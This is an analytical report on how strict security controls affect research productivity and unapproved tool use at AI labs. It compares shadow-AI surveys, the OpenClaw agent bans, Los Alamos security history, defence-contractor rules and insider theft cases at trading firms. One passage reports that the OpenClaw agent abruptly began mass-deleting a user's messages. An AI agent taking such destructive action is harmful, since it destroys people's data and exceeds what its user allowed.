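The drop from two-thirds in June to half in October does not show a trend, because one figure covers "using" a tool and the other covers using it every month. The figures may also include people who did not knowingly break a rule. According to *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), some shadow AI consists of features in software that the employer already provides. An employee could start using one after an update without knowing that it needed approval.

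Unapproved use is also common where controls are loose. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) reports that workers turn to outside AI tools when their employer's training and oversight fail to keep up. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after it found that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, so the ban can't have caused that leak. If employers with loose controls and employers with strict ones both have the problem, you can't tell from a high rate at a strict employer how much its controls added.

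Strictness may vary within a company. According to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), top executives are about twice as likely as frontline workers to put speed ahead of security controls on AI. Executives also tend to settle disputes over exceptions, so some unapproved use may start with executives who have the authority to approve it.

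Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model of staff bringing their own AI tools to work, in which a ban barely reduces the risk. That would make bans nearly useless, which is a weaker claim than that they are harmful, and the result depends on the numbers the model's makers chose. IBM, which sells security services, found that breached companies with a lot of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. This suggests that unapproved AI tools can be costly, but IBM compared companies by how much shadow AI they had, not by how strict their controls were.

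### What followed the OpenClaw bans

In early 2026 several companies told staff not to use OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run on a user's computer and act on its own initiative. According to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, Jason Grad told the 20 employees of a tech start-up to keep the agent off company hardware and away from work accounts. A Meta executive told a team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) says that Meta banned the agent, which goes further than the instruction WIRED described. The companies had good reason to worry, since the OECD entry also lists security flaws, including one that let people bypass authentication.

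Little is known about what staff did next. Valere, another company in WIRED's report, relaxed its ban and allowed a test on an old computer. Summer Yue, who leads safety and alignment work in Meta's superintelligence group, wrote on X in late February that OpenClaw had abruptly started mass-deleting messages, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Neither Krebs nor WIRED establishes that Yue broke a rule. The reported instruction covered one team's work laptops, and Yue may have used a personal machine. But an agent on a personal machine can still do damage if it can open a work account, which is why Grad's rule covered accounts as well as hardware.

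Meta's staff also had a reason to try new agents. Mann and Holmes report in *Meta Officially Ties Employee Performance to AI Usage* that the company began to consider AI use when judging employees' performance. A company that rewards AI use and bans a popular agent needs to offer a good substitute. Suppliers saw the demand, and Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* describes companies preparing versions for the workplace. None of these accounts gives the number of employees who kept using OpenClaw after a ban, so they can't settle either claim.

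### Making the approved route faster

None of the research on workarounds recommends giving up controls. Adams and Sasse wanted companies to reduce the number of passwords and explain the threats, and the technology company they studied decided to give people with many passwords a single sign-on. Kirlappos and colleagues found 19 participants who behaved securely because it took almost no effort or was already part of another routine. One worked in an office with shared desks, where everyone had to put their papers away overnight.

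The easiest improvement for an AI lab is probably to answer IT requests faster. In the multinational, 38 of 118 people blamed slow IT support for their workarounds, and a lab can shorten the wait without allowing anything new, as Figma did with self-service approval. AI labs also have an advantage with AI tools, because they can give researchers the lab's own models to use on confidential code. Some researchers will still want to try a rival's model, and the October survey suggests that people who have approved tools still use unapproved ones.

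The strong claim is least plausible for model weights, because a limit on outgoing data leaves researchers few ways to move them to a home computer. It is more plausible for research ideas, since someone who finds the approved notes system tiresome can type a summary into a private account in five minutes. A lab should therefore worry more about workarounds when it tightens the tools that researchers use to write and talk about their work. (This is an inference from how the controls operate.)

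### A before-and-after test

A lab can test both claims by introducing a control to some teams before others, and it should choose the first teams at random. Figma started its staged rollout with the people who ran the fewest unknown programs, which was a sensible way to avoid trouble but would have made a comparison misleading. The lab should count three things in both groups, for perhaps three months before the control starts and three months after the first few weeks of initial problems. The figures below are invented.

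| Researchers per 100 who | Teams without the control, before and after | Teams with the control, before and after | Increase due to the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in from an unmanaged device | 10, then 12 | 10, then 18 | 6 |
| Used an unapproved account for work | 30, then 45 | 30, then 50 | 5 |
| Sent work files to a private account or outside service | 8, then 8 | 8, then 11 | 3 |

The comparison group matters most for AI tools because their use is growing anyway. If 20 of every 100 researchers started using unapproved accounts after a control was introduced, but 15 would have done so regardless, a lab without a comparison group would blame the control for all 20.

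In this example the weak claim is true, but the strong claim depends on how risky the unmanaged devices are. The six extra users per 100 are well below the 20% needed to cancel the control's benefit in the first calculation, but slightly above the roughly 5% needed if home computers are as risky as the second calculation assumed. The lab could narrow this range by hiring a security firm to attack a sample of laptops with and without the control, along with some volunteers' home computers set up with dummy files.

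Chance could also explain a gap of this size. With 250 researchers in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of six points or more about 6% of the time, and more often if members of the same team behave alike. A small lab may need to run the test longer or combine results from several controls.

Some controls distort the counts. If the lab starts refusing sign-ins from unmanaged devices, the count of those sign-ins drops to zero even if people e-mail files to themselves and work on them at home, so the lab has to rely on the count of transfers. Researchers in the restricted teams may also borrow an unrestricted colleague's machine or login, as some staff at the multinational did. The lab should therefore assign whole teams to each group and check for shared accounts.

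Software that looks for unapproved tools misses some of them. Canale and Soulis built an open-source detector that searches Windows computers for AI agents and shows the user a notice without blocking anything. In their tests, only about one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently, and the detector misses agents inside the Linux environment that Windows offers to developers. It does not run on Macs, and no program on a company laptop can find an agent on a home computer. An anonymous survey of both groups can reveal some of the use that the software misses, if managers promise not to punish honest answers.

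A count of transfers also can't show why someone sent a file. Most people who send files to a private account may want to finish a task at home, but an engineer at the trading firm Citadel who got around its controls was stealing code. The lab should investigate unusual transfers individually and use the group totals only to judge the control. If most of the increase comes from one team, such as the engineers who test GPU drivers, the lab can change the control for that team and keep it for the others.

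## Research under strict security at national laboratories and defence contractors

No AI lab appears to have published a before-and-after test of its security controls, so anyone judging an exemption for researchers' computers has to look at organisations that have done research under strict rules for decades. US nuclear weapons laboratories have produced excellent research under much tighter rules than AI labs appear to apply, but hardly anyone measured how much the rules slowed that work. The one large loss with an official cost figure came from a sudden shutdown, not from everyday controls.

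### Groves's compartments

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and divided its work into compartments. Scientists were supposed to know what their own task required and little else, even if a colleague on another part of the project had the answer they needed.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had realised early that an atomic bomb was possible, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that rules against scientists comparing notes had delayed it by 18 months, Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. Szilard thought American scientists should have realised by autumn 1940 that they could produce enough light uranium, the rare form used in a bomb, but the rules kept them from doing so. British scientists, who could compare notes, passed the conclusion to the US government in mid-1941. If the Americans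 had reached it in 1940, Szilard said, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

The 18 months is Szilard's guess, and he had a strong opinion on the subject. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he openly opposed the Army's compartmentalization, and Groves saw him as troublesome at best and an enemy agent at worst. His main example dates from before Groves took charge in September 1942, so it is better evidence about secrecy in the project's first years than about Groves's rules.

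Groves was himself under orders to save every day he could. Goldberg (1995) notes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of many critical components. If the factories making uranium and plutonium needed more time than the physicists did, a rule that slowed the physicists may not have delayed the bomb.

### Free talk inside the fence at Los Alamos

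At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, scientists could discuss their work fairly freely with one another but hardly at all with anyone outside. Groves had wanted to put them in uniform but gave way when many potential recruits objected. The lab's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on free discussion inside the lab and accepted tight controls at its boundary in return.

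The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how Los Alamos combined open discussion inside the lab with strict controls on contact with the outside. The lab did not regulate internal conversation, and it gave documents to anyone whose work they would help. Groves complained that a weekly colloquium revealed too much about the wider project, so he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. The site had fences, guards and passes. From December 1943 the authorities censored private mail, and until autumn 1944 residents could leave the area only in an emergency.

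The success of Los Alamos can't settle the argument over strict controls, because nobody ran a second project with different rules. People who favour strict controls can point out that the lab designed its weapons in under three years under strict security. Their opponents can reply that it succeeded because Oppenheimer protected free discussion from Groves's attempts to restrict it.

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both scientists at Los Alamos, passed weapon designs to the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. Both had legitimate access, so perimeter security did not stop them, and free discussion inside the lab probably gave them more to pass on. But stricter compartments might have slowed everyone else's work as well, so the spying does not show whether the lab should have imposed them.

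The Los Alamos bargain is more relevant to an AI lab's research ideas than to its laptops. Groves limited what scientists could say and where they could go, and the disputes with Oppenheimer were not about the tools they used. An AI lab that lets all its researchers read one another's code has adopted the open exchange that Los Alamos allowed internally. Unless the lab also controls its boundary, for instance with managed devices and limits on outgoing data, it has adopted the openness that researchers like without the restrictions that accompanied it.

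### The tightening after 1999

In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American physicist whom investigators suspected of giving nuclear secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information.

The case drew attention to security across the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories. The American Institute of Physics reported that in June 1999 a panel of presidential advisers wrote that the department "embodied science at its best and security of secrets at its worst". According to Nextgov's *Cybersecurity holes persist at DOE labs, study finds* (1999), the panel found many vulnerabilities in the weapons laboratories' computer networks and a "business as usual" attitude among middle managers. In May 2000 staff at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives with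 sensitive weapons data were missing, and the drives turned up behind a photocopier in June.

The department responded with lie-detector tests for key staff, a "security czar" and a policy of zero tolerance for security lapses. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), a review of the hard-drive incident by two former members of Congress, reported a "devastating effect" on morale and productivity at Los Alamos. The review relied on dozens of interviews, a questionnaire and visits, not on counts of experiments or resignations. It attributed the effect to the whole incident, including a criminal investigation and public criticism, so no one can tell how much of the effect came from new rules.

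In Baker and Hamilton's most concrete example, some staff could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. Presumably, nobody was allowed to leave a classified computer running unattended. A locked room might have given the same protection without interrupting the program. Baker and Hamilton complained that such rules changed often, sometimes under political pressure, and that managers did not consult the people who had to follow them.

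They still wanted tight security, with encrypted drives, bar codes on disks, records of who entered and left the vaults, and access only for people who needed it. They objected to zero tolerance because frightened staff hide mistakes. Staff had noticed the missing drives on 7 May, and the rules required a report within eight hours, but senior managers did not hear about it until 1 June.

In 2002 the Commission on Science and Security, chaired by former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, examined all the department's laboratories. It concluded that the department's policies risked undermining both its security and its science. It also found that spending on security had no underlying rationale and did not account for the research lost because of the measures. The department had therefore tightened its rules without the kind of calculation set out earlier for an AI lab.

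In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre wrote that the department's secrets were on a few "islands" in an "ocean" of unclassified work. He wanted it to guard the islands well instead of spreading its effort across the ocean. The rules introduced after 1999 had also applied to laboratories that did no secret work. The commission also wanted laboratory directors to be responsible for both science and security. According to AIP, the department said it had begun to implement 39 of the 45 recommendations.

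Evidence on recruitment is thinner. Hamre warned that badly designed rules could drive scientists away. The only related figure in his article is the rise in foreign students' share of total staff at the unclassified laboratories, from 16% in 1996 to 19% in 2000. This neither supports nor refutes his warning, because most of that period came before the new rules and the figure excludes the weapons laboratories, where the rules were harshest.

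About a decade later, the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* examined the three weapons laboratories again. According to Lab Manager's *Strained Relations Between NNSA and National Security Laboratories Threatens Quality of Science*, the study's committee found that safety and security had improved so much that they no longer needed special attention. But staff and managers felt micromanaged by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that oversees the laboratories. In one case, NNSA headquarters had tried to overrule a laboratory's scientific judgement about how to do a task. The committee wanted less reporting and more trust between the NNSA and the laboratories.

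These complaints are about supervision in general, and laptop policy is at most a small part of that. A later commission also named excessive oversight as the main problem at the department's laboratories, but the watchdog group POGO disputed the finding in *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*. POGO conceded that red tape may hurt productivity at some laboratories but argued that others still need close supervision.

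### The 2004 shutdown over disks that never existed

On 7 July 2004 staff at Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. On 16 July the director stopped all work at the laboratory except activities he designated critical.

*Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reported that employees had created inventory numbers for disks that never existed and later falsified records to cover up the error. The Energy Department cut by two-thirds the fee it paid the University of California for running the laboratory, CBS News reported. Fear of the zero-tolerance policy that Baker and Hamilton had criticised may have contributed to the cover-up, but that is a guess.

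Managers sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk and restarted the safest first. Almost all of the 341 low-risk activities resumed by mid-August. Almost all of the 18 riskiest, which included work with nuclear materials and classified disks, resumed between October 2004 and February 2005. Some critical work that had continued under special supervision did not return to normal until May.

| Who made the estimate | Cost | What it covers |
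|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $121 million | Pay and other direct costs of stopped activities, worked out by formula |
| Los Alamos's figure with support costs added | About $155 million | Also includes administration that supported stopped activities |
| NNSA | $370 million | All costs of each unit until its last activity resumed; an upper limit |
| Other Energy Department sites | $13.2 million | A separate, narrower stoppage of work with classified disks and drives |

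GAO illustrates the difference between the first and third figures with an invented unit that costs $10,000 a day and spends 40% of its time on low-risk work. Once that work resumed, Los Alamos would count a loss of $6,000 a day, but NNSA would still count the full $10,000. GAO judged neither total accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how people spent their time. Reconstructing the records for the months from October would have taken more than 16,000 hours and cost about $1.6 million. An AI lab that wants to know what a security stoppage costs should give staff a way to record lost time from the first day.

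Los Alamos cost more than $1.5 billion a year to run, so its own estimate of the stoppage's cost was at most 8% of a year's budget and NNSA's was at most 25%. The lasting damage to research seems to have been smaller. Programme managers told GAO that almost all programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005 and that the nuclear weapons programme had changed only one major delivery date. During the stoppage, some scientists wrote papers or worked through a backlog of low-risk projects.

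Some of the shutdown's losses were harder to make up. One explosives test took place a year late, and NNSA put the cost of delays to a plutonium facility at $14 million. The laboratory also cancelled a training session for international nuclear inspectors, and some of them went into the field without it. The shutdown also damaged trust. *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* (Physics Today, March 2005) described a director at odds with many of his staff.

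The $370 million is a poor estimate of what strict security costs, because the shutdown was as much about safety, after a year of accidents that included plutonium contamination and electric shocks. The $13.2 million is a better guide to the cost of stopping work for security alone. In late July the Energy Department ordered its other sites to stop work with sensitive classified disks and drives until they had counted and secured them. The other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, reported costs of about $4.7 million and $2.6 million. Almost all sites resumed this work within six weeks. The sites counted costs differently and GAO could not check the figures, but stopping only the affected work was clearly much cheaper than stopping everything.

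### When the tool is on the other network

Weapons laboratories keep classified work on networks that don't connect directly to the internet or to their own open networks. To bring a file in, staff typically scan it and copy it across on a disk or through a one-way link. Taking a file out is slower, because an authorised reviewer must first check that it contains nothing secret. (Procedures differ between sites.)

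A researcher on the classified side who needs a tool from the open side can deal with this in several ways:

- Write and test the code on the open network with simplified or invented data, then copy the finished version across.
- Use packages from an internal store that support staff update in batches.
- Ask for permission to install the tool on the classified network, which may take weeks or months.
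- Work on something unclassified until the tool arrives.

The first two ways are little trouble if the researcher can plan ahead. They work badly for someone who discovers a missing package mid-calculation, or whose error appears only with the real data, because each attempted fix may require another transfer.

Removable disks and drives were one way to carry information between machines, but Los Alamos kept losing track of them. In late 2003 it held more than 80,000 classified disks, drives and similar items. It cut that number to about 35,000, and then to 20,000 during the shutdown, by moving information onto secure networks and destroying surplus items. Security specialists then kept the remaining items in 20 central libraries. The laboratory expected to get below 5,000 by expanding its classified network.

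An AI lab could learn more from this reduction than from the shutdown. Los Alamos extended the approved system, which gave researchers less reason to take the risk of carrying data by hand. An AI lab that bars researchers from copying data to laptops could similarly reduce their need to do so by giving them fast storage and good editing tools on the cluster.

### ChatGPT on a weapons supercomputer

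In 2025 Los Alamos brought an OpenAI reasoning model, one of the most sought-after outside tools, onto its classified side. OpenAI had announced plans in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* to put the model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories to share.

Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a passage from the article in which a laboratory employee named Grider says that demand was immediately overwhelming and that people became dependent on the tool surprisingly fast.

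In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network. Researchers could now use it to study subjects such as the ageing of plutonium. The laboratory had always planned the move, but Venado spent its first year on open research in materials science, medicine and energy. The researchers doing that work lost access to a powerful machine when it moved, although the laboratory planned another for basic research in 2026.

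Researchers on the classified side also got the model late. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025, and had already released GPT-5 by the time of the laboratory's announcement on 28 August. A delay of a few months matters little to a physicist who had no such model before, but it would matter much more to an AI researcher whose job is to improve on the newest model.

Weapons researchers could use a frontier model under strict security, but giving them access took an agreement with the developer, an armed delivery and a supercomputer. An AI lab would find it easier to give its researchers access to its own models under such security. Neither Keating's quoted account nor the laboratory's announcement measures how much research time the model saved or how much had been lost without one.

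### What defence contractors must do to their laptops

Many defence contractors work under milder rules that cover sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. They must protect it according to NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The version the Defense Department currently enforces has 110 requirements, and the department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks whether contractors meet them.

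CMMC has three levels. The first covers basic precautions, the second covers all 110 requirements, and the third adds 24 more for information that capable states are likely to target. The department began putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025 and planned to require outside assessments more widely from November 2026.

The table sets the second level against the five exceptions that AI researchers want. The last column is partly inference.

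| Exception | What the standard requires | What a contractor can still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Local administrator rights | Least privilege; ordinary accounts for ordinary work; a log of privileged actions | A separate administrator account for an engineer who needs one |
| Free installation of software | Control and monitoring of what users install; either a blocklist or an allowlist | Many new programs without prior approval, if the contractor chooses a blocklist |
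| Personal devices | Control of mobile devices and of connections to outside systems | A personal computer that shows only a remote desktop and can't store or process the protected information |
| Dual appointments | Screening of people before they get access | A second job, if the protected information stays on approved systems |
| Cluster access from anywhere | Monitored, encrypted connections through managed entry points, with a second factor | Work from home or a hotel |

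These rules are less strict than many engineers might expect. A contractor can meet the software requirement without an allowlist like Figma's, and the remote-desktop allowance is looser than RAND's 2026 rule on personal devices. The requirements also apply mainly to systems that handle the protected information or help secure the systems that do. A contractor can keep that information in a separate part of its network and leave other machines outside the assessment.

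A cloud service that stores or processes the protected information for a contractor must meet the federal security standard FedRAMP Moderate or an equivalent. An engineer therefore can't paste a controlled drawing into an ordinary chatbot, but may be able to use an approved government version of the same product.

In its 2024 rule, the Defense Department estimated that an outside assessment at the second level, with the yearly confirmations that follow, costs a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. For a company with 500 engineers, the larger figure is about $79 per engineer per year, which would pay for less than ten minutes of an AI researcher's time at the $500 an hour assumed earlier.

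These estimates leave out most of what an engineer would notice. The department did not count the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors with this information should have been meeting them since the end of 2017. It did count new security work for the third level, which it put at about $21 million once and $4 million a year for a larger company. With the one-time cost spread over three years, the total is about $11 million a year. An AI lab with the same costs would break even if the work cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion theft by about 1.1 percentage points.

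None of these figures measures how fast engineers work under the rules, and no one appears to have published a comparison of their speed before and after. The department's inspector general also found in 2019 that contractors were not applying the requirements consistently, which is partly why the department introduced outside assessments. The existence of the rules therefore doesn't show how much of the industry actually followed them.

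### How well the comparison fits AI labs

Strict controls do less financial and competitive harm to a weapons laboratory than to an AI lab. NNSA agreed to reimburse almost all the costs of Los Alamos's 2004 shutdown, though $14.3 million was still in dispute when GAO reported. No rival laboratory could take Los Alamos's customers while it was closed. An AI lab that stopped most of its work for a month would have to pay its staff itself while competitors kept working.

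The weapons programmes could absorb months of delay by shortening the time for analysis and still meet most of their delivery dates. An AI lab that plans to release a new model within months can absorb less delay. This is mainly a reason to avoid long stoppages and slow approvals, because a control that takes a few minutes a week takes up the same share of working time in a fast field as in a slow one.

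Nuclear weapons designers also have few other places to do the same work in the United States, so their staying doesn't show that they find the rules acceptable. AI researchers can apply to several rival labs, so harsh rules may be riskier for their employers.

Security clearances, with their vetting and threat of prosecution, give weapons laboratories protection that AI labs can't easily copy. That protection might justify more freedom inside the boundary, as Oppenheimer allowed. But Fuchs and Hall both spied despite having clearance, so an AI lab without such vetting has even more reason to limit what each person can access.

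For endpoints, the most important difference between weapons laboratories and AI labs is probably their dependence on open-source software. Weapons laboratories write many of their main programs themselves and use them for decades, so a researcher may be able to use the same batch of approved packages for a long time. An AI researcher's packages change far too often for the manual checks that suit a classified network, so an AI lab would have to automate most of those checks.

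That makes Hamre's distinction between islands and ocean especially useful for AI labs. Suppose that each researcher on an isolated network loses an hour a week, or 2.5% of working time, to transfers and missing tools. If a lab isolated all 500 of its researchers, it would lose $12.5 million a year, and it would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion theft by 1.25 percentage points to break even. If it isolated only the 50 people whom RAND would allow to work directly with the weights, it would lose $1.25 million a year and would have to cut that chance by about 0.13 points.

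## Research under strict security at trading firms

Quantitative trading firms use mathematical models and software to decide what to buy and sell. They resemble AI labs more closely than weapons laboratories do, because delays lose them money while their rivals keep trading. Citadel, a Chicago firm, blocked storage devices on researchers' computers as early as 2010, and G-Research in London encrypts its source code. Court records show that determined insiders still got secrets out of both firms. Nobody appears to have measured how much research time these measures take up.

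### How close the comparison is

A trading firm's researchers look for patterns in market data, turn them into algorithms and test them on large computer clusters. A rival that obtains the results can skip years of trial and error, much as a rival AI lab could with a stolen training method.

The two industries also recruit similar people. Yihao Pu, who stole files from Citadel, had a computer science degree from Cornell, programmed in Python and had interned at Google, according to the *Government's Sentencing Memorandum Concerning Defendant Yihao Pu* (2015), by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois. Ke Xu, who stole from G-Research, had graduated third in a class of 250 in mathematics at Cambridge, according to Chellel and Hodges's *A Chinese maths prodigy turned hedge fund coder*.

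Trading firms' secrets are mostly code, data and know-how, so they compare better to an AI lab's research ideas than to its model weights. The incentives also differ, because a stolen trading strategy harms almost only the firm that developed it, while stolen weights could harm many outsiders. Trading firms are therefore a fair guide to how much security a company buys when it bears nearly all the loss.

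### What Citadel and G-Research enforce

The Citadel column below covers Pu's time at the firm and is based on the prosecutors' memorandum and his lawyers' account. The G-Research column is based on court judgments and the company's job advertisements.

| | Citadel, 2010–11 | G-Research, recently |
|---|---|---|
| Storage devices | USB ports disabled; all external storage banned | Not public |
| Administrator rights | Pu's job did not give him these rights on his work computer | Not public |
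| Monitoring | Staff's computer activity and suspicious file transfers | Tools that scan for protected material |
| Access to code | Pu could open some algorithms' outputs but not their source code | Encrypted code hosting; approval workflows for access |
| Remote access | Not public | At least one data scientist could log in from a laptop |

Citadel also questioned Pu about using a file-sharing program without authorisation, so staff evidently weren't free to run any program they liked. Tradeworx, Pu's previous employer, may have been less strict. The memorandum says the firm limited and monitored network access, but doesn't mention disabled ports. Little similar detail is public about Two Sigma and Jane Street, two other large firms. The filings on Citadel and G-Research don't describe limits on web browsing or e-mail.

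In court, a company may make its security sound stricter than it is. To win a trade-secrets case, it generally has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect the information, so it has a reason to list every control and leave out the exceptions. The Citadel evidence is also 15 years old.

### Packages and computing clusters

Neither firm has said publicly how a researcher installs a new Python package or how long approval takes, which is what an AI lab would most like to know. G-Research's advertisement for a *Software Engineer* in the team that protects its intellectual property asks for controls that support researchers' work "without creating unnecessary friction". This is a stated aim, and the advertisement doesn't show whether researchers think the company achieves it.

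The same page quotes a research intern who was surprised to be able to run a significant number of jobs on the company's compute farm, much as a full-time researcher could. Recruiters choose such quotations, but this one suggests that a firm can guard its code closely and still give ample computing power even to someone who will leave in a few months. Another G-Research advertisement, for an *Infrastructure Security Engineer*, mentions systems with different security levels in different zones. This would resemble the islands of tight security that Hamre wanted at the weapons laboratories if researchers can use newer tools in a less sensitive zone, but the advertisement doesn't specify whether they can.

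### Pu's thefts from Tradeworx and Citadel

Pu stole from two firms in succession. In March 2010, the day before he resigned from Tradeworx, he copied the entire source code of its trading strategy to a personal hard drive. The firm's controls did not stop him, and nothing in the memorandum suggests that Tradeworx noticed at the time.

He joined Citadel that May. From about 11 November he bypassed the controls on his work computer, and he went on to copy thousands of files to his own devices. Citadel confronted him on 26 August 2011, after noticing his computer using a suspicious amount of network resources. The block on storage devices had therefore failed, and monitoring had detected the activity only after about nine and a half months.

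Limits on access seem to have protected more than the disabled ports did. Pu's lawyers, Flachsbart, Gurland and O'Brien (2014), wrote in *Yihao Ben Pu's Submission in Aid of Sentencing* that he had no access to the source code of Citadel's trading algorithms. He took mainly the numbers the algorithms produced, along with three minor code files from a colleague, Sahil Uppal. At Tradeworx, where he had access to the source code, he took all of it.

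One witness told the FBI that Pu was clever enough to work out the code from those numbers, but the defence and its expert said this was impossible. AI labs face a similar problem when a rival uses their model's outputs to train its own.

Pu tried to trade with the stolen data and lost about $40,000. He and Uppal pleaded guilty in August 2014. In 2015 a judge sentenced Pu to three years in prison and Uppal to three years' probation for obstructing justice, and ordered each to pay Citadel about $760,000 for its investigation, according to the prosecutors' press release, *Computer Analyst Sentenced To Three Years In Prison For Stealing Trade Secrets*.

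The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit then threw out Pu's sentence and the order that he repay Citadel, but not his conviction, and sent the case back for a new sentence (*United States v. Yihao Pu*, 2016). The trial judge had found that Pu intended to cause a loss of about $12.3 million, the amount the two firms had spent developing the secrets. The appeals court found no evidence that he meant to cause a loss of that size, and both sides agreed that the firms had suffered no actual loss of the kind that counts in sentencing.

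The court was deciding what Pu intended, not what the secrets were worth, but the case is still a reason for caution about any figure for theft in a break-even calculation. If someone copies a model that a lab spent $200 million training, the lab's loss could be much smaller or much larger than $200 million. Investigation costs are easier to count. Citadel said it had spent its $760,000 on outside lawyers and computer specialists in less than four weeks, though the appeal court wanted a fuller account of that money.

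### Two cases at G-Research

Xu joined G-Research in 2012 and later opened restricted files and copied valuable trading code. After accepting a job in Hong Kong, he deleted around 150,000 documents, according to Out-Law News' *Hedge fund analyst jailed for stealing lines of code*. Security cameras recorded him leaving the building with a large suitcase. The file restrictions did not stop him, but the company must have discovered the theft quickly, since police arrested him in Hong Kong just over a week after he resigned.

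Even when a thief is caught within days, the owner may not get the secrets back. Xu pleaded guilty and received four years in prison, and the court ordered him to hand over his computers and return every copy of the stolen secrets. He breached the order twice and received another 18 months, according to the barristers' chambers 3RB. Its barristers represented Trenchant, the associated company that prosecuted him.

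In the second case, a data scientist named Pierre Allain photographed his laptop's screen, which did not require him to defeat any control on the computer. On Friday 21 March 2025 he accepted a job at Citadel Securities, one of G-Research's main competitors. Between Saturday and Monday, the day he resigned, he took 1,087 photographs while the laptop was logged in to G-Research's systems, according to the High Court of Justice's *Braunford LLP & Anor v Pierre Allain* (2025). He used an iPad that Citadel Securities had just given him as a welcome present. He had also been writing notes containing confidential information since at least July 2024.

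This is a civil case. Allain admits that he took the photographs and wrote the notes, and that they contain a substantial amount of confidential information. He says he took the pictures on impulse as a memory aid, shared none of them and caused no substantial harm. The court planned to try the case in February 2026.

G-Research's controls did not prevent the copying. The company realised something was wrong soon after Allain resigned, and within three days it had a court order to copy his devices. The searches that followed revealed the photographs, but by then the notes were at least eight months old.

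Photographing a screen is a serious threat to research ideas but almost none to model weights. If each photograph showed 4,000 characters, all 1,087 would hold about 4.3 megabytes of text, enough for many research memos. Copying a one-terabyte model this way would take 250 million photographs. Remote desktops and locked-down laptops can't stop people from photographing a screen, but an AI lab can limit how many documents each person may open and investigate sudden bursts of weekend reading.

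A newer American case may eventually reveal more. In January 2025 prosecutors charged a former employee of the trading firm Headlands Technologies with stealing its secrets, as Lee (2026) reports in *Extra*. The defendant's lawyer said the client wrote the code. Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial*, which almost certainly concerns the same case, reports that the defendant, accused of taking "billion-dollar code", denied the charges before a New York jury. In August 2026 prosecutors proposed closing the courtroom for parts of the proceedings. If trading firms' secrets stay sealed even at trial, outsiders will probably still learn little about how the firms protect them.

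A lab can't use these cases, or the LastPass and Disney breaches, to estimate how often such controls work, because people whom a disabled port deterred from copying anything don't appear in court records. None of the three men got around a rule to do his job faster, so their cases provide little evidence about whether strict rules drive honest researchers to unapproved tools.

### Why profits don't settle the question

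Citadel told prosecutors that its strategies in the markets concerned were among its most profitable. It produced this valuable research under strict controls, so good computational research is possible on a locked-down machine. This doesn't show that the controls had only minor drawbacks.

Suppose a trading firm would earn $1 billion a year without security controls, and that controls waste 5% of its research time. If profits fall in proportion, the firm earns $950 million. An outsider would see a very successful firm and couldn't tell that it had lost $50 million, especially if profits vary by more than that from year to year. Profits may also depend on fast connections, cheap borrowing and good data, in which case slower research would reduce them by less than 5%, and an outsider could infer even less about the controls from them.

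Looking only at successful firms also gives a biased sample, because it leaves out any firm that adopted strict controls, fell behind and closed. As with defence contractors, nobody appears to have published a comparison of firms before and after they adopted such controls.

A trading firm can also judge a new algorithm by whether it makes money, and may use a good one for some time. AI researchers probably depend more on newly published software, so slow approval could hinder their work more than a trader's. This is a reason for AI labs to copy the trading firms' limits on storage devices and code access before copying any restrictions they may place on new packages.

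### Pay and paid leave

High pay might persuade researchers to tolerate rules they dislike, but the few salaries in the court records don't show that Citadel paid Pu much extra to work under stricter rules. Citadel gave him a base salary of $110,000 and two one-off payments of $20,000 each, for a total of $150,000. Tradeworx had paid him $147,000 in salary and bonus. Pu was just out of university and could have expected larger bonuses later, so his pay alone can't establish whether firms pay researchers more to accept strict rules.

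High pay doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Xu received a bonus of £400,000 and resented it because he thought he deserved £1.1 million. No account of his case suggests that security rules bothered him.

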